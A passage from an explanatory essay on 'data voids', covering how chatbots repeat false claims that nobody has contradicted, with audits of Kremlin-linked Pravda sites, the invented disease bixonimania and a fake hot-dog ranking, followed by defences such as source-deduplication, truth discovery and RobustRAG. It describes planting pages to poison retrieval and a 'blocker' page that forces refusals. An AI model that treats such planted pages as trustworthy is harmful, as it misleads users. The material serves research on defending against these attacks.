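A topic can be a data void even when somebody has written the truth about it. With fragmented concepts, someone has contradicted the false claim, but the reader's search doesn't find the contradiction, so Goldberg's receptivity condition isn't met. Breaking news doesn't meet his time condition, and that kind of void usually closes once reporters cover the story.

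### Kremlin claims in four chatbots

The main dispute about data voids and chatbots concerns the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin stories in bulk. In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suspected the network of "grooming" chatbots, which means publishing falsehoods in the hope that they will enter training data or the search results chatbots read.

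*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Each prompt asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of links. The researchers recorded whether each answer supported the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

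Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The citations depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| General claims that major news outlets had debunked | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | Did fighters of the Azov battalion burn an effigy of Trump? | 160 | 14 (9%) |
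| Detailed claims that only pro-Kremlin sites had published | Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites when they find nothing better. They describe the claims in the last row as too obscure for anyone to have debunked. The NewsGuard claims were also narrow, but NewsGuard had publicly identified them as false. So 14 of the 34 citations were for claims that someone had contested online.

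Most answers that cited Pravda did not endorse its claims. Four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Ten called the claim unverified, nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, and one identified Pravda itself as a source of disinformation. The other ten described "conflicting reports", which could leave a reader thinking that two respectable sources disagreed.

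Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site, while Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations of Pravda sites. A lack of better pages may explain why Copilot cited Pravda, but 17 of the 21 false answers did not link to a Pravda site and need another explanation. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots were making things up, partly because several of them gave the same false answer to the same question. That is weak evidence when the only choices are yes and no, because two chatbots that guess will often agree.

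The low rate of false answers is evidence against the thesis. In the laboratory, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of lies about invented people after a single report, but here it supported 13.5% of the false claims. One likely reason is that a claim about secret weapons laboratories in Armenia resembles many that journalists have debunked. It therefore conflicts with what a model has learned, even if nobody has denied that particular story, while a claim about an invented person's birthplace does not.

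### Whether the network groomed the chatbots

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions. But a network that floods the web might succeed only on topics where it has no competition, because better pages would outrank its own elsewhere. The pattern they found fits that explanation as well as theirs.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Grooming would explain why the false pages exist, and a data void would explain why a chatbot finds them and little else. NewsGuard's idea of grooming included search results, so it would apply to a chatbot that cites a Pravda page because no other page covers the subject. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network republishes pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media cover them, and that an operation aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics.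 That is a good argument against deliberate targeting, but a network that republishes everything will still fill many voids by accident.

Counting citations also can't show whether falsehoods entered the training data, because a chatbot that learned a false claim in training would state it from memory, probably without linking to the site it came from. The audit is therefore better evidence about search than about training. The 17 false answers without a Pravda link would be more useful for studying training.

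There is a further difficulty with the comparison between narrow and general questions. The researchers wrote the narrow ones to match particular Pravda stories, so a search might have found those stories because the wording was similar, not because other pages were missing. Four of the questions help to separate these explanations, because they ask about biological weapons laboratories in two countries at two levels of detail. Copilot answered each of them eight times and cited Pravda sites this often:

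| | Laboratories in Armenia | Laboratories in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Question with details such as the number of laboratories | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The two plain questions were identical except for the country. The detailed questions brought up fewer Pravda sites than the plain ones, or none, which is the opposite of what we would expect if close wording were the main cause. The difference between the countries fits the data-void explanation better, since journalists have written far more about the claims about Ukraine. However, this compares only four questions in one chatbot, and all 34 citations in the audit came from five questions.

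It remains unclear why NewsGuard's figure was so much higher. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor its rules for scoring answers, and that it counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Their own test also included three easier questions, but these can't account for the whole gap, because even if all 21 false answers had come from the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, the rate would have been only 13%.

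### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how text on the web reaches language models. The disease supposedly turns eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts about it in early 2024 and then two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that has not been peer reviewed.

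The team filled the papers with signs that they were fake. One of them, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), has a lead author whose name roughly translates as "lying loser". In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she also made up the university and its city. *Bixonimania* describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

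Some of the paper's errors are scientific. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red. It also sorts patients into skin types with letters such as Q and Z, although the scale it names runs from I to VI. The disease was therefore uncontested only in the sense that no other page denied it, because the paper contradicts both itself and physics and medicine that any capable model would have learned.

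Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays the answers that Nature collected. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the questions named the disease, so a chatbot might only have accepted the user's premise, as with the invented blood test "serum neurostatin". But others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light, so the chatbot must have got the name from somewhere other than the question.

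Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show how web text becomes training data, but these first answers came within weeks of the first blog post. That is very little time to train and release a model, so the chatbots probably found the pages by searching. The later answers could have come from either training or search.

When Osmanovic Thunström described only pink eyelids, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They did not treat bixonimania as a likely diagnosis, and brought it up after she had ruled out the common causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. This is consistent with competing explanations having protected her from the false claim until she eliminated them.

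The claim then began to look corroborated. *Bixonimania* already cited three invented studies with the disease's name in their titles, two of them dated 2023, before the first blog post. Later, a real paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* cited the fake work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made chatbots more confident that the disease was real, although she gives no measurements from before and after. The journal paper added no independent evidence, because its information about the disease came from the fake work.

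The disease became contested in the spring of 2026, when *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March, Nature published its account on 7 April, and the preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' preprint on 10 April for "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several AI systems then began to give corrected answers. The process took about two years, even though anyone who read the methods section could have seen that the trial was fake. That warning did not stop the chatbots, but their answers changed after others published articles about the hoax.

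### A hot-dog contest that nobody held

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain ran a faster test with a web page that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, with seven and a half at a South Dakota championship that did not exist. Gizmodo notes that Google's data showed practically no searches on the subject, so his page had no competition.

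Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's systems were repeating the ranking. Gemini gave it almost word for word in its app and in AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, but Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude had judged the page unreliable or just hadn't found it yet. Only the first explanation would show that a system can reject a false claim when a single page is the only source.

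In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Germain recalled that the systems repeating the claim had at first sometimes flagged the page as a possible joke. After he added a statement that it was serious, they presented the ranking as true for a while. A page's content can therefore make a model cautious even when no other page disagrees, but here the author's own assurance was enough to remove that caution.

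Germain's false claim was harder to displace than it had been to plant. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he described how Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published her own article, naming herself champion of a later contest in Paris. The chatbot she tried to influence still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several other pages now mentioned his victory, including his BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, debunking the claim helped it beat a newer one. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the small experiments in which models learned claims from documents that called them false.

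The answers changed after the BBC published the story. When Gizmodo asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview replied that none were known for it. ChatGPT listed four of the best-known names in technology journalism as hypothetical champions. When asked for real information, it traced the claim to "a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's page. By the On Point broadcast of 27 May, Google's AI was describing the idea as a "deliberate internet hoax". Germain said the false answer had lasted for weeks.

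ChatGPT's list of hot-dog-eating journalists shows that discrediting a false page doesn't provide true information to replace it. There was still no real information on the subject, so ChatGPT produced some likely names, though it labeled them as hypothetical.

Correcting one answer didn't fix the underlying weakness. Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were supposedly good at hula-hooping. After the BBC story came out, the host of the Scientific American interview searched for this during the interview and got an AI Overview that presented his invented officers as real. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google changed its spam policy in May to name attempts to manipulate AI answers. Germain told On Point that he found someone else doing the same thing on the day of the change.

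Businesses have more to gain from this than reporters do. According to Gizmodo, Germain found that AI answers described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects". AI answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts drew on press releases from firms they recommended. Germain also cited a study which found that when someone asked for the best product of some kind, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post ranking itself first roughly 44% of the time.

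A popular subject can contain many small data voids, one for each product that no independent reviewer has tested. Many people have written about cannabis and its side effects, for example, but perhaps only the manufacturer has written about a particular brand's gummies.

### Answers before and after a fact check

Bixonimania and the hot-dog page suggest that a published contradiction changes what chatbots answer, but nobody planned either case as a before-and-after comparison. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, set up a routine comparison of this kind in February 2026. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models just before they published their article and again afterwards.

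In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Many entries cover more than one model. Most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real, for example, and Grok mistook a fire in Glasgow for an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so the numbers don't give an error rate.

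Models often gave better answers after Full Fact published its fact checks. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture later rejected it. Grok and one Gemini model also corrected their answers about a fake image of burning ambulances and a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins, and both referred to Full Fact's articles. Other news reports might have appeared in the meantime, but these references make it likely that the fact checks themselves changed at least some of the answers.

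Five of the six errors after publication had persisted from before. Two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. The sixth error was new and came from Grok, which had attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check, it dropped the quotation but denied that he was the mayor.

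The models also rejected some true information, so their errors did not all come from accepting claims that nobody had yet disputed. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and continued to do so after Full Fact explained where the footage came from. Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

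Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it. Full Fact's articles were already online by then, so the result can't show what the website would have answered before anyone had published a correction. Full Fact had also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google's newest generation of models.

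OpenAI replied that the developer channel differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. The second point is serious because a model that can't see a picture has to guess from the surrounding text, and most of the 39 errors concerned pictures and videos. These errors are better evidence about how answers change after a correction than about how often chatbots believe written claims.

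### Foreign propaganda that others had already debunked

Chatbots did better in a test of false stories that journalists had already investigated. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each, a neutral one and a leading one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

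On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to begin with an accurate reply or challenge the false premise, analyse the claim or its sources correctly, and reach the right conclusion. An answer that met only some of these conditions counted as muddled. The remaining quarter is therefore not comparable with the 5% in Alyukov and colleagues' audit, which counted only answers that confirmed the false claim.

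NPR also compared chatbots with search engines. It counted a search as a complete failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an AI answer as one when it met none of the three conditions. By this measure, chatbots failed least often and the AI summaries above search results failed most often, with search engines in between. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones for which they appeared.

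This is good evidence that chatbots can use a contradicting source when one exists. It is weaker evidence about uncontested claims, because NewsGuard had written a fact check of every story, and events like the shelling of the monastery had also drawn ordinary news coverage. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whose working paper NPR describes, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were sparse. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

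Even so, a few answers in NPR's test expressed doubt without relying on a rival account. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI replied that it could find no confirmation from either government.

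The second answer sensibly treated the lack of government comment as evidence against the story, because a government would probably have responded to a story of that size. But this doubt appeared only in the sixth paragraph, and many readers would have stopped long before then. The answer had opened by attributing the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine.

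The amount of contradiction a chatbot can find also depends on language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a chatbot that found a Turkish source, the only one that had debunked a conspiracy theory, and summarized it in English. But in a recent Nature study, models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A government that controls the press can keep its claims uncontested in one language even when people contest them freely in another.

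### When contrary knowledge stays out of the answer

Data voids explain less when a model's training already gives it enough information to reject a claim. Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, one summary suggested using glue to keep cheese from sliding off pizza, and another recommended eating small rocks. Both claims were contested, because any competent model has learned from its training data that people shouldn't eat glue or rocks.

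The claims may still have been uncontested in the search results. People who write about pizza have no reason to warn readers against glue, just as nobody had reason to write that vaccine production would not harm sharks. The model could then have caught the error only by using its own knowledge. The models that Kawada and Kellis tested gave their own knowledge too little weight when a text contained a proposed answer, and something similar may have happened here.

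The cannabis gummies are a more ordinary version of the same problem. A model with general knowledge about cannabis could doubt that any brand is free from side effects, even if no page criticizes that brand. Grok's mistake about Mamdani needs a different explanation, because many pages name him as mayor and more writing would not have prevented it. Chatbots evidently make errors on well-covered topics too.

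### How often people ask such questions

Google, OpenAI and DuckDuckGo have defended their systems by arguing that the test questions were unrepresentative. Google called NPR's questions "rare", and Google and OpenAI told Germain that nobody asks about hot-dog-eating journalists. Alyukov and colleagues largely agree about the risk from propaganda. They argue that a false claim reaches someone only if the person asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then fail.

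Each of these questions is rare, but rare questions could add up to a large share of what people ask. Google has encouraged longer and more specific ones. When it announced its new search box in May 2026, its head of search, Liz Reid, gave the example of a day's hike with dog-friendly trails and a lunch spot with convenient parking. Each added condition reduces the number of pages that could answer the question, which makes it less likely that one page will contradict another.

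Breaking news can also lead many people to ask about a topic in a data void at once. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how many questions concern such topics on a normal day. Alyukov and colleagues have suggested that the companies publish aggregated data on what people ask, which would help outsiders estimate the number.

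## What can be done when nothing disagrees

Many methods for handling unreliable sources start by looking for disagreement, but a remedy for uncontested claims needs some other reason for doubt. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares retrieved pages in pairs, classifies any conflict it finds, and favours the more credible source. On three sets of questions, most of which involved conflicting pages, its accuracy was 5 to 6 percentage points higher than the best rival's. When it finds no conflict, it answers as an ordinary retrieval system would, so it would still tell the student that Edvin Tarrow trained in Leipzig.

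### Requiring two independent sources

Newsrooms have long required reporters to have two independent sources. An AI system could likewise accept a claim only after a second independent source supports it.

Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulation of a model that keeps learning from the news. Reports of 500 true claims and 171 lies arrived over 30 simulated days. Half of the true claims had one source, 30% had two and 20% had three. Each lie spread as an original with ten verbatim copies, as an original with ten reworded copies, or through two sources that agreed on it without copying each other. A copy detector sorted the reports into groups. The simulation assumed, based on measurements with real articles, that the detector caught 92% of verbatim copies and no reworded ones. The table shows the share of claims that each rule accepted.

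| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Coordinated lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two groups of reports | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Approval by a judge that is right 90% of the time | 90% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Two groups and that judge's approval | 44% | 8% | 12% | 12% |

The two-source rule rejected half of the true claims because half of them had only one source. When Metales and colleagues lowered the share of true claims with only one source to 20%, the rule accepted 80% of true claims, and when they raised the share to 80%, it accepted 22%. On a thinly covered topic, where almost every true claim has a single source, the rule rejects nearly everything.

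The rule also let in 57% of the copied lies, because a single missed copy looks like a second source. That matches the chance of missing at least one of ten copies, 1 − 0.92¹⁰. With 20 copies the chance would be 81%, so sending more copies helps a liar.

The judge in the third row did much better, but the researchers assumed it was right 90% of the time. The real models they tested accepted true and false claims about invented people at almost the same rate.

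Evidence from real search answers also suggests that the rule would withhold many correct answers. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that went back to the same origin. In total, 43.8% lacked two independent sources, including answers with only one supporting source or no valid citation. A strict rule would have withheld all of these, though a longer search might have found a second source for some.

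The rule also needs a test of independence. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes tracing each record back to its origins and treating two records as independent only if both have known origins and share none. This works in a system that logs the origins of its records, but few web pages cite sources for their facts. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) tested a related rule, which raises the grade of a weakly supported claim when an independent chain of sources backs it. It correctly withheld the upgrade in eight control cases, including one where the chains shared an upstream source. But the experiments did not include claims whose support was weak for natural reasons, which are the ones that matter here.

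Asking several AI agents to check a claim doesn't provide a second source if they all read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared a feed of evidence and accepted rumours more than half the time. This remained true when the agents took a majority vote, and when a judge who could see the original material reviewed their reports.

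### Showing the judge one report from each group of copies

A milder remedy is to remove the copies before a judge reads the evidence, and still let the judge decide. Metales and colleagues tested this in the same simulation with four language models as judges. The next table shows what each judge accepted when the lies spread through verbatim copies.

| Judge | Lies, all reports shown | Lies, one report per group | Truths, all reports shown | Truths, one report per group |
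|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies cut the share of lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points and the share of true claims accepted by at most 4.2 points on average. That loss of true claims is far smaller than under the two-source rule, because a true claim with only one source can still be accepted.

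Gemini 2.5 Flash gained least because it usually accepted the first report, so hiding the other ten could hardly change its verdict. When Flash saw only one report, the model trained on the claims Flash approved absorbed 87% of the lies about invented people, compared with 88% when Flash saw every copy. Hiding the copies helped mainly with lies that contradicted known facts, where the share absorbed fell from 50% to 32%. These lies conflicted with facts in Flash's memory, so repetition had made Flash more likely to accept them.

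Removing copies therefore stops a judge from overcounting evidence, but doesn't make it check a single report more carefully. It would have no effect on the page about Tarrow, which has no copies. It also can't make up for a judge that rejects too many true claims. With Llama 3.2 as judge, 41% of the accepted claims in the simulation were false, because it rejected true claims more often than lies. Removing copies lowered this to 33%, still above the quarter that were false without any filter.

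Reworded copies need a different detector. Metales and colleagues measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later report was missing from an earlier one. A rewrite usually keeps the earlier report's details, while a reporter working separately tends to add new ones. If less than 40% were new, the detector counted the later report as a copy. It caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add details.

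The researchers then ran both detectors on real news articles into which they had inserted the claims. With copies removed, phi4 accepted 14% of reworded lies instead of 67%. When the rewriter also made up extra details, phi4 accepted 34%. Removing copies also lowered acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well as lies.

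Removing copies barely helped against coordinated lies. When two sources agree on a lie but write separate articles, neither article is a copy, so the judge still sees both. phi4 accepted 62% of these lies with all reports shown and 61% after copy removal. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text, at who owns the outlets and when each article appeared.

### Judging a source by its record

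When a page is the only source for a claim, its website may still make many other claims that a reader can check. Truth-discovery algorithms use those other claims to estimate how accurate each source is. They start without a list of correct answers, so they estimate how likely each claim is to be true from the accuracy of its sources, then update each source's accuracy based on how likely its claims are, and repeat.

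Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied this idea at Google to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Their full method also allows for mistakes by that software. The simpler version assumes, like the earlier calculation about Tarrow's page, that a source's errors fall evenly on the n possible wrong answers. A source with accuracy A then gets this weight:

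weight = n × A / (1 − A)

For each possible answer, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the sources that give it, or uses 1 if no source gives it. It divides each result by the total for all the answers to get probabilities. It then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims and repeats the process.

Suppose the local-history site that discusses Tarrow makes three claims, and two other sites cover some of the same topics. Let n be 10 and let every site start with an accuracy of 80%, which gives each site a weight of 40.

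| Claim on the local-history site | The other two sites | Probability in round 1 | Probability in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cathedral organ dates from 1911 | Both say 1902 | 40 / (1,600 + 40 + 9) = 2% | Almost 0% |
| Tarrow built the chapel organ | Both agree | 64,000 / (64,000 + 10) = almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Tarrow trained in Leipzig | Neither mentions it | 40 / (40 + 10) = 80% | 61% |

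After round 1, the site's accuracy is the average of 2%, 100% and 80%, which is 61%. After round 2 it is 54%, and further rounds bring it close to 50%, which is its record on the two claims that other sites also cover.

In this model, a claim that only one source makes always gets a probability equal to that source's estimated accuracy. This is sensible if the source's errors are scattered, and it means a well-kept but obscure site can be believed without a second source. But if no other site covers any of a source's claims, the source's estimated accuracy stays at the assumed starting figure of 80%. Dong and colleagues left such sources out of some versions of the model.

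The method does not protect against a site that lies about only one subject. Suppose a site copies 99 correct facts from an encyclopedia and adds one lie on a subject nobody else covers. Other sites confirm the 99 facts, so after one round the site's estimated accuracy is (99 × 100% + 80%)/100, or 99.8%. The method then assigns the lie a probability of 99.8% too.

Dong and colleagues recognised parts of this problem. They listed copied content and trivial facts as matters for future work, giving the example of a Hindi film site that repeatedly states its films are in Hindi. Of the 100 websites they examined with scores above 0.9, they judged 85 trustworthy and found that 12 had too few non-trivial facts.

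The scores did add information that popularity doesn't provide. Only 20 of those 85 trustworthy sites had a score above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

The main practical limit was a lack of data. The software extracted fewer than five facts from 74% of web addresses, and the researchers could score only about 119 million pages, roughly 6% of the total. Current language models could probably extract more, but many small sites would still make few claims that other sources also cover.

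### Taking a vote among pages

Security researchers have developed defences for the case where an attacker plants a page among the search results. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG, which stops one page from influencing how the model reads the others. The model reads each page separately and either answers the question or outputs "I don't know". The system then discards keywords that appear in few of these answers, and the model writes a final answer from the rest.

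For short factual questions, a keyword survives if it appears in at least this many answers:

threshold = the smaller of 0.2 × n and 3

Here n is the number of pages from which the model could answer. If all ten pages yield an answer, the threshold is 2, so the system discards a word that only one planted page supports. If only one page yields an answer, as with Tarrow, the threshold is 0.2 and "Leipzig" survives. A word supported by only one page survives whenever n is five or less. Xiang and colleagues lowered the threshold for small n on purpose, because otherwise the system could discard every keyword.

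The defence works well when there are enough pages. With one malicious page among ten, some attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against an ordinary system, but none succeeded more than 15% of the time against RobustRAG. On questions about recent news, one version answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, about the same as an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, it was mathematically guaranteed to answer correctly whatever an attacker wrote on one of the ten pages. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

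Xiang and colleagues state that no such defence can work unless useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones. A vote can also remove a true claim that appears on only one page. If the archive published Tarrow's workshop register after six genealogy sites had copied "Leipzig", the system would get answers from seven pages, the threshold would be 1.4, and "Utrecht" would be discarded because only one page supported it.

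Shen, Imana and colleagues' *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for contradictions instead of counting words. The system also gets a separate answer from each page, then marks every pair that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of pages without a contradiction, and breaks ties in favour of pages the search engine ranked higher. They prove that the chance of keeping a malicious page becomes very small as the number of pages grows, provided that an attacker controls no more than a fifth of them and the system reliably detects contradictions.

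The proof also assumes that a malicious page contradicts the honest ones. Shen and colleagues consider this reasonable because an attacker wants the model to say something it would not otherwise say, such as recommending a different product. The assumption holds when honest pages already answer the question, but no honest page covered the subject of Thomas Germain's page about hot-dog-eating journalists. When no two answers contradict each other, the largest consistent set contains every page, including the false one.

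Other defences treat close agreement as suspicious, because an attacker may plant several similar pages. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups the retrieved pages by meaning and removes groups that look coordinated. This works less well when the search returns only a few planted pages, and it may remove honest pages that agree closely. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that attackers write their pages to look relevant, fluent and plausible, so any defence that examines only the surface of the text relies on something the attacker controls.

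### Setting a prior instead of a fixed rule

Pham Van and Tran (2026) show in *Don't Pick a Winner* that any fixed rule for choosing between a retrieved text and a model's memory can suit one collection of pages and do badly on another. They score a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, the same penalty discussed earlier, so a system should answer only when its confidence is above 50%.

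Let π be the share of questions for which the retrieved text gives the right answer. The average score of a fixed rule is then:

score = π × (score when the text is right) + (1 − π) × (score when the text is wrong)

Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject, and a fraction π of the pages on it are right. The model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and scores 0 if it abstains. If it always follows the text, it scores 2π − 1 per question on average. If it knows π, it can get the better of the two scores by following the text when π is above 50% and abstaining when it is below. For example, if only 30% of pages are right, following them loses an average of 0.4 points per question, and abstaining loses nothing.

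For questions like the one about Tarrow, π therefore determines whether the system should answer, but it doesn't help the system tell a true page from a false one.

Pham Van and Tran tested the theory with a benchmark called GRACE, which keeps each question the same and changes only the supporting text. The text contains the right fact, a wrong one, both, or neither. They scored each method by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a Qwen model, most existing methods scored between 64 and 72 when the text was right, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Methods that relied on memory avoided these very low scores but did worse when the text was right.

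The researchers' own system asks the model six times for what it knows about the question and estimates how reliable each statement is. It then writes an answer that keeps what the text says separate from what the model knows. Finally, a small classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the system adjusts the answers that came from the text to suit the user's value of π:

new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75]

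The 0.25 is the share of training questions that came with a fully correct text. Suppose the classifier gives an answer from the text a 50% chance of being correct. If the user sets π at 10%, that chance falls to 25%, and the system abstains unless another answer does better. Setting π at 90% instead raises the 50% to 96%.

With the Qwen model, the system scored 45.3 on GRACE, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. With a Llama model, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. The gains came from questions on which the model had useful knowledge. On a set of questions about housing law, where the Qwen model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, while a plain reading of the text scored 11.4. Raising π to 99% increased the system's score to 8.8. Pham Van and Tran had predicted that the gains would vanish where the model lacks knowledge, as it does for most uncontested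 claims on thinly covered topics.

They also set a single π for a whole collection of questions, but a search assistant would need different values for different kinds of question, such as a lower one for health claims on a manufacturer's site than for dates on a local historian's. Someone would have to estimate these values by checking random samples of pages. The classifier can also be badly calibrated on new material. On one outside test, it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right only 18% of the time.

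Attackers can also exploit greater caution. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes an attack in which a single planted "blocker" page makes a system refuse to answer. Someone who wants to hide a true fact could use such a page against a system that abstains easily.

### Searching for what else should exist

An assistant could also ask what else would exist if a claim were true, and search for that. Unlike the two-source rule, this doesn't require another page that states the same claim. The evidence for this proposal is indirect.

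Germain wrote on his page that he had competed in a hot-dog championship in South Dakota. A real championship would have an organiser, a venue and other competitors, and some of them would probably have mentioned it online. An assistant could search for an announcement by the organiser and a post by any other competitor, even one that doesn't name Germain.

Suppose 80% of real contests have an announcement that the assistant could find, and 60% have a post by a competitor. For an invented contest, suppose each search has a 2% chance of turning up something that looks right. If both searches fail and the two results are independent, the odds that the contest took place change by this factor:

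(0.2 / 0.98) × (0.4 / 0.98) ≈ 0.083

If both searches fail, a claim that started with an 80% chance of being true has a 25% chance. If the assistant rejected every claim for which both searches failed, it would reject 8% of the real contests and 96% of the invented ones. The calculation uses the silence formula from earlier, except that the missing text is now one that would support the claim.

The searches may not be independent, though. Some small events leave nothing on the web, so every search for them fails. If 15% of real contests are like this, the factor can't fall below 0.15, however many different traces the assistant looks for.

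The proposal works best for claims about recent public events. It would do little for Tarrow, because a nineteenth-century apprenticeship would seldom leave anything that a search could find. If a search had a 2% chance of finding a trace of a real apprenticeship in Leipzig, finding none would reduce the odds that it happened by only about 2%.

A liar can fake the traces too. The team that invented bixonimania also made up studies, a university and a city. But each fake trace takes effort and gives the assistant something else to check, such as whether the organiser's site has the same owner as the page making the claim.

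AI assistants already reason this way in some answers. In NPR's test, Meta AI noted that neither government had confirmed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France. But the models didn't question invented blood tests, which suggests they seldom reason this way unless something prompts them. Researchers could test the proposal by giving an assistant equal numbers of real and invented small events, each described on a single page. They could then compare how many of each it accepts with and without an instruction to look for other traces.

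### Telling the reader that the evidence is thin

An assistant can state a claim and say that only one source supports it, rather than reject the claim. The reader can then decide whether the matter is worth more research.

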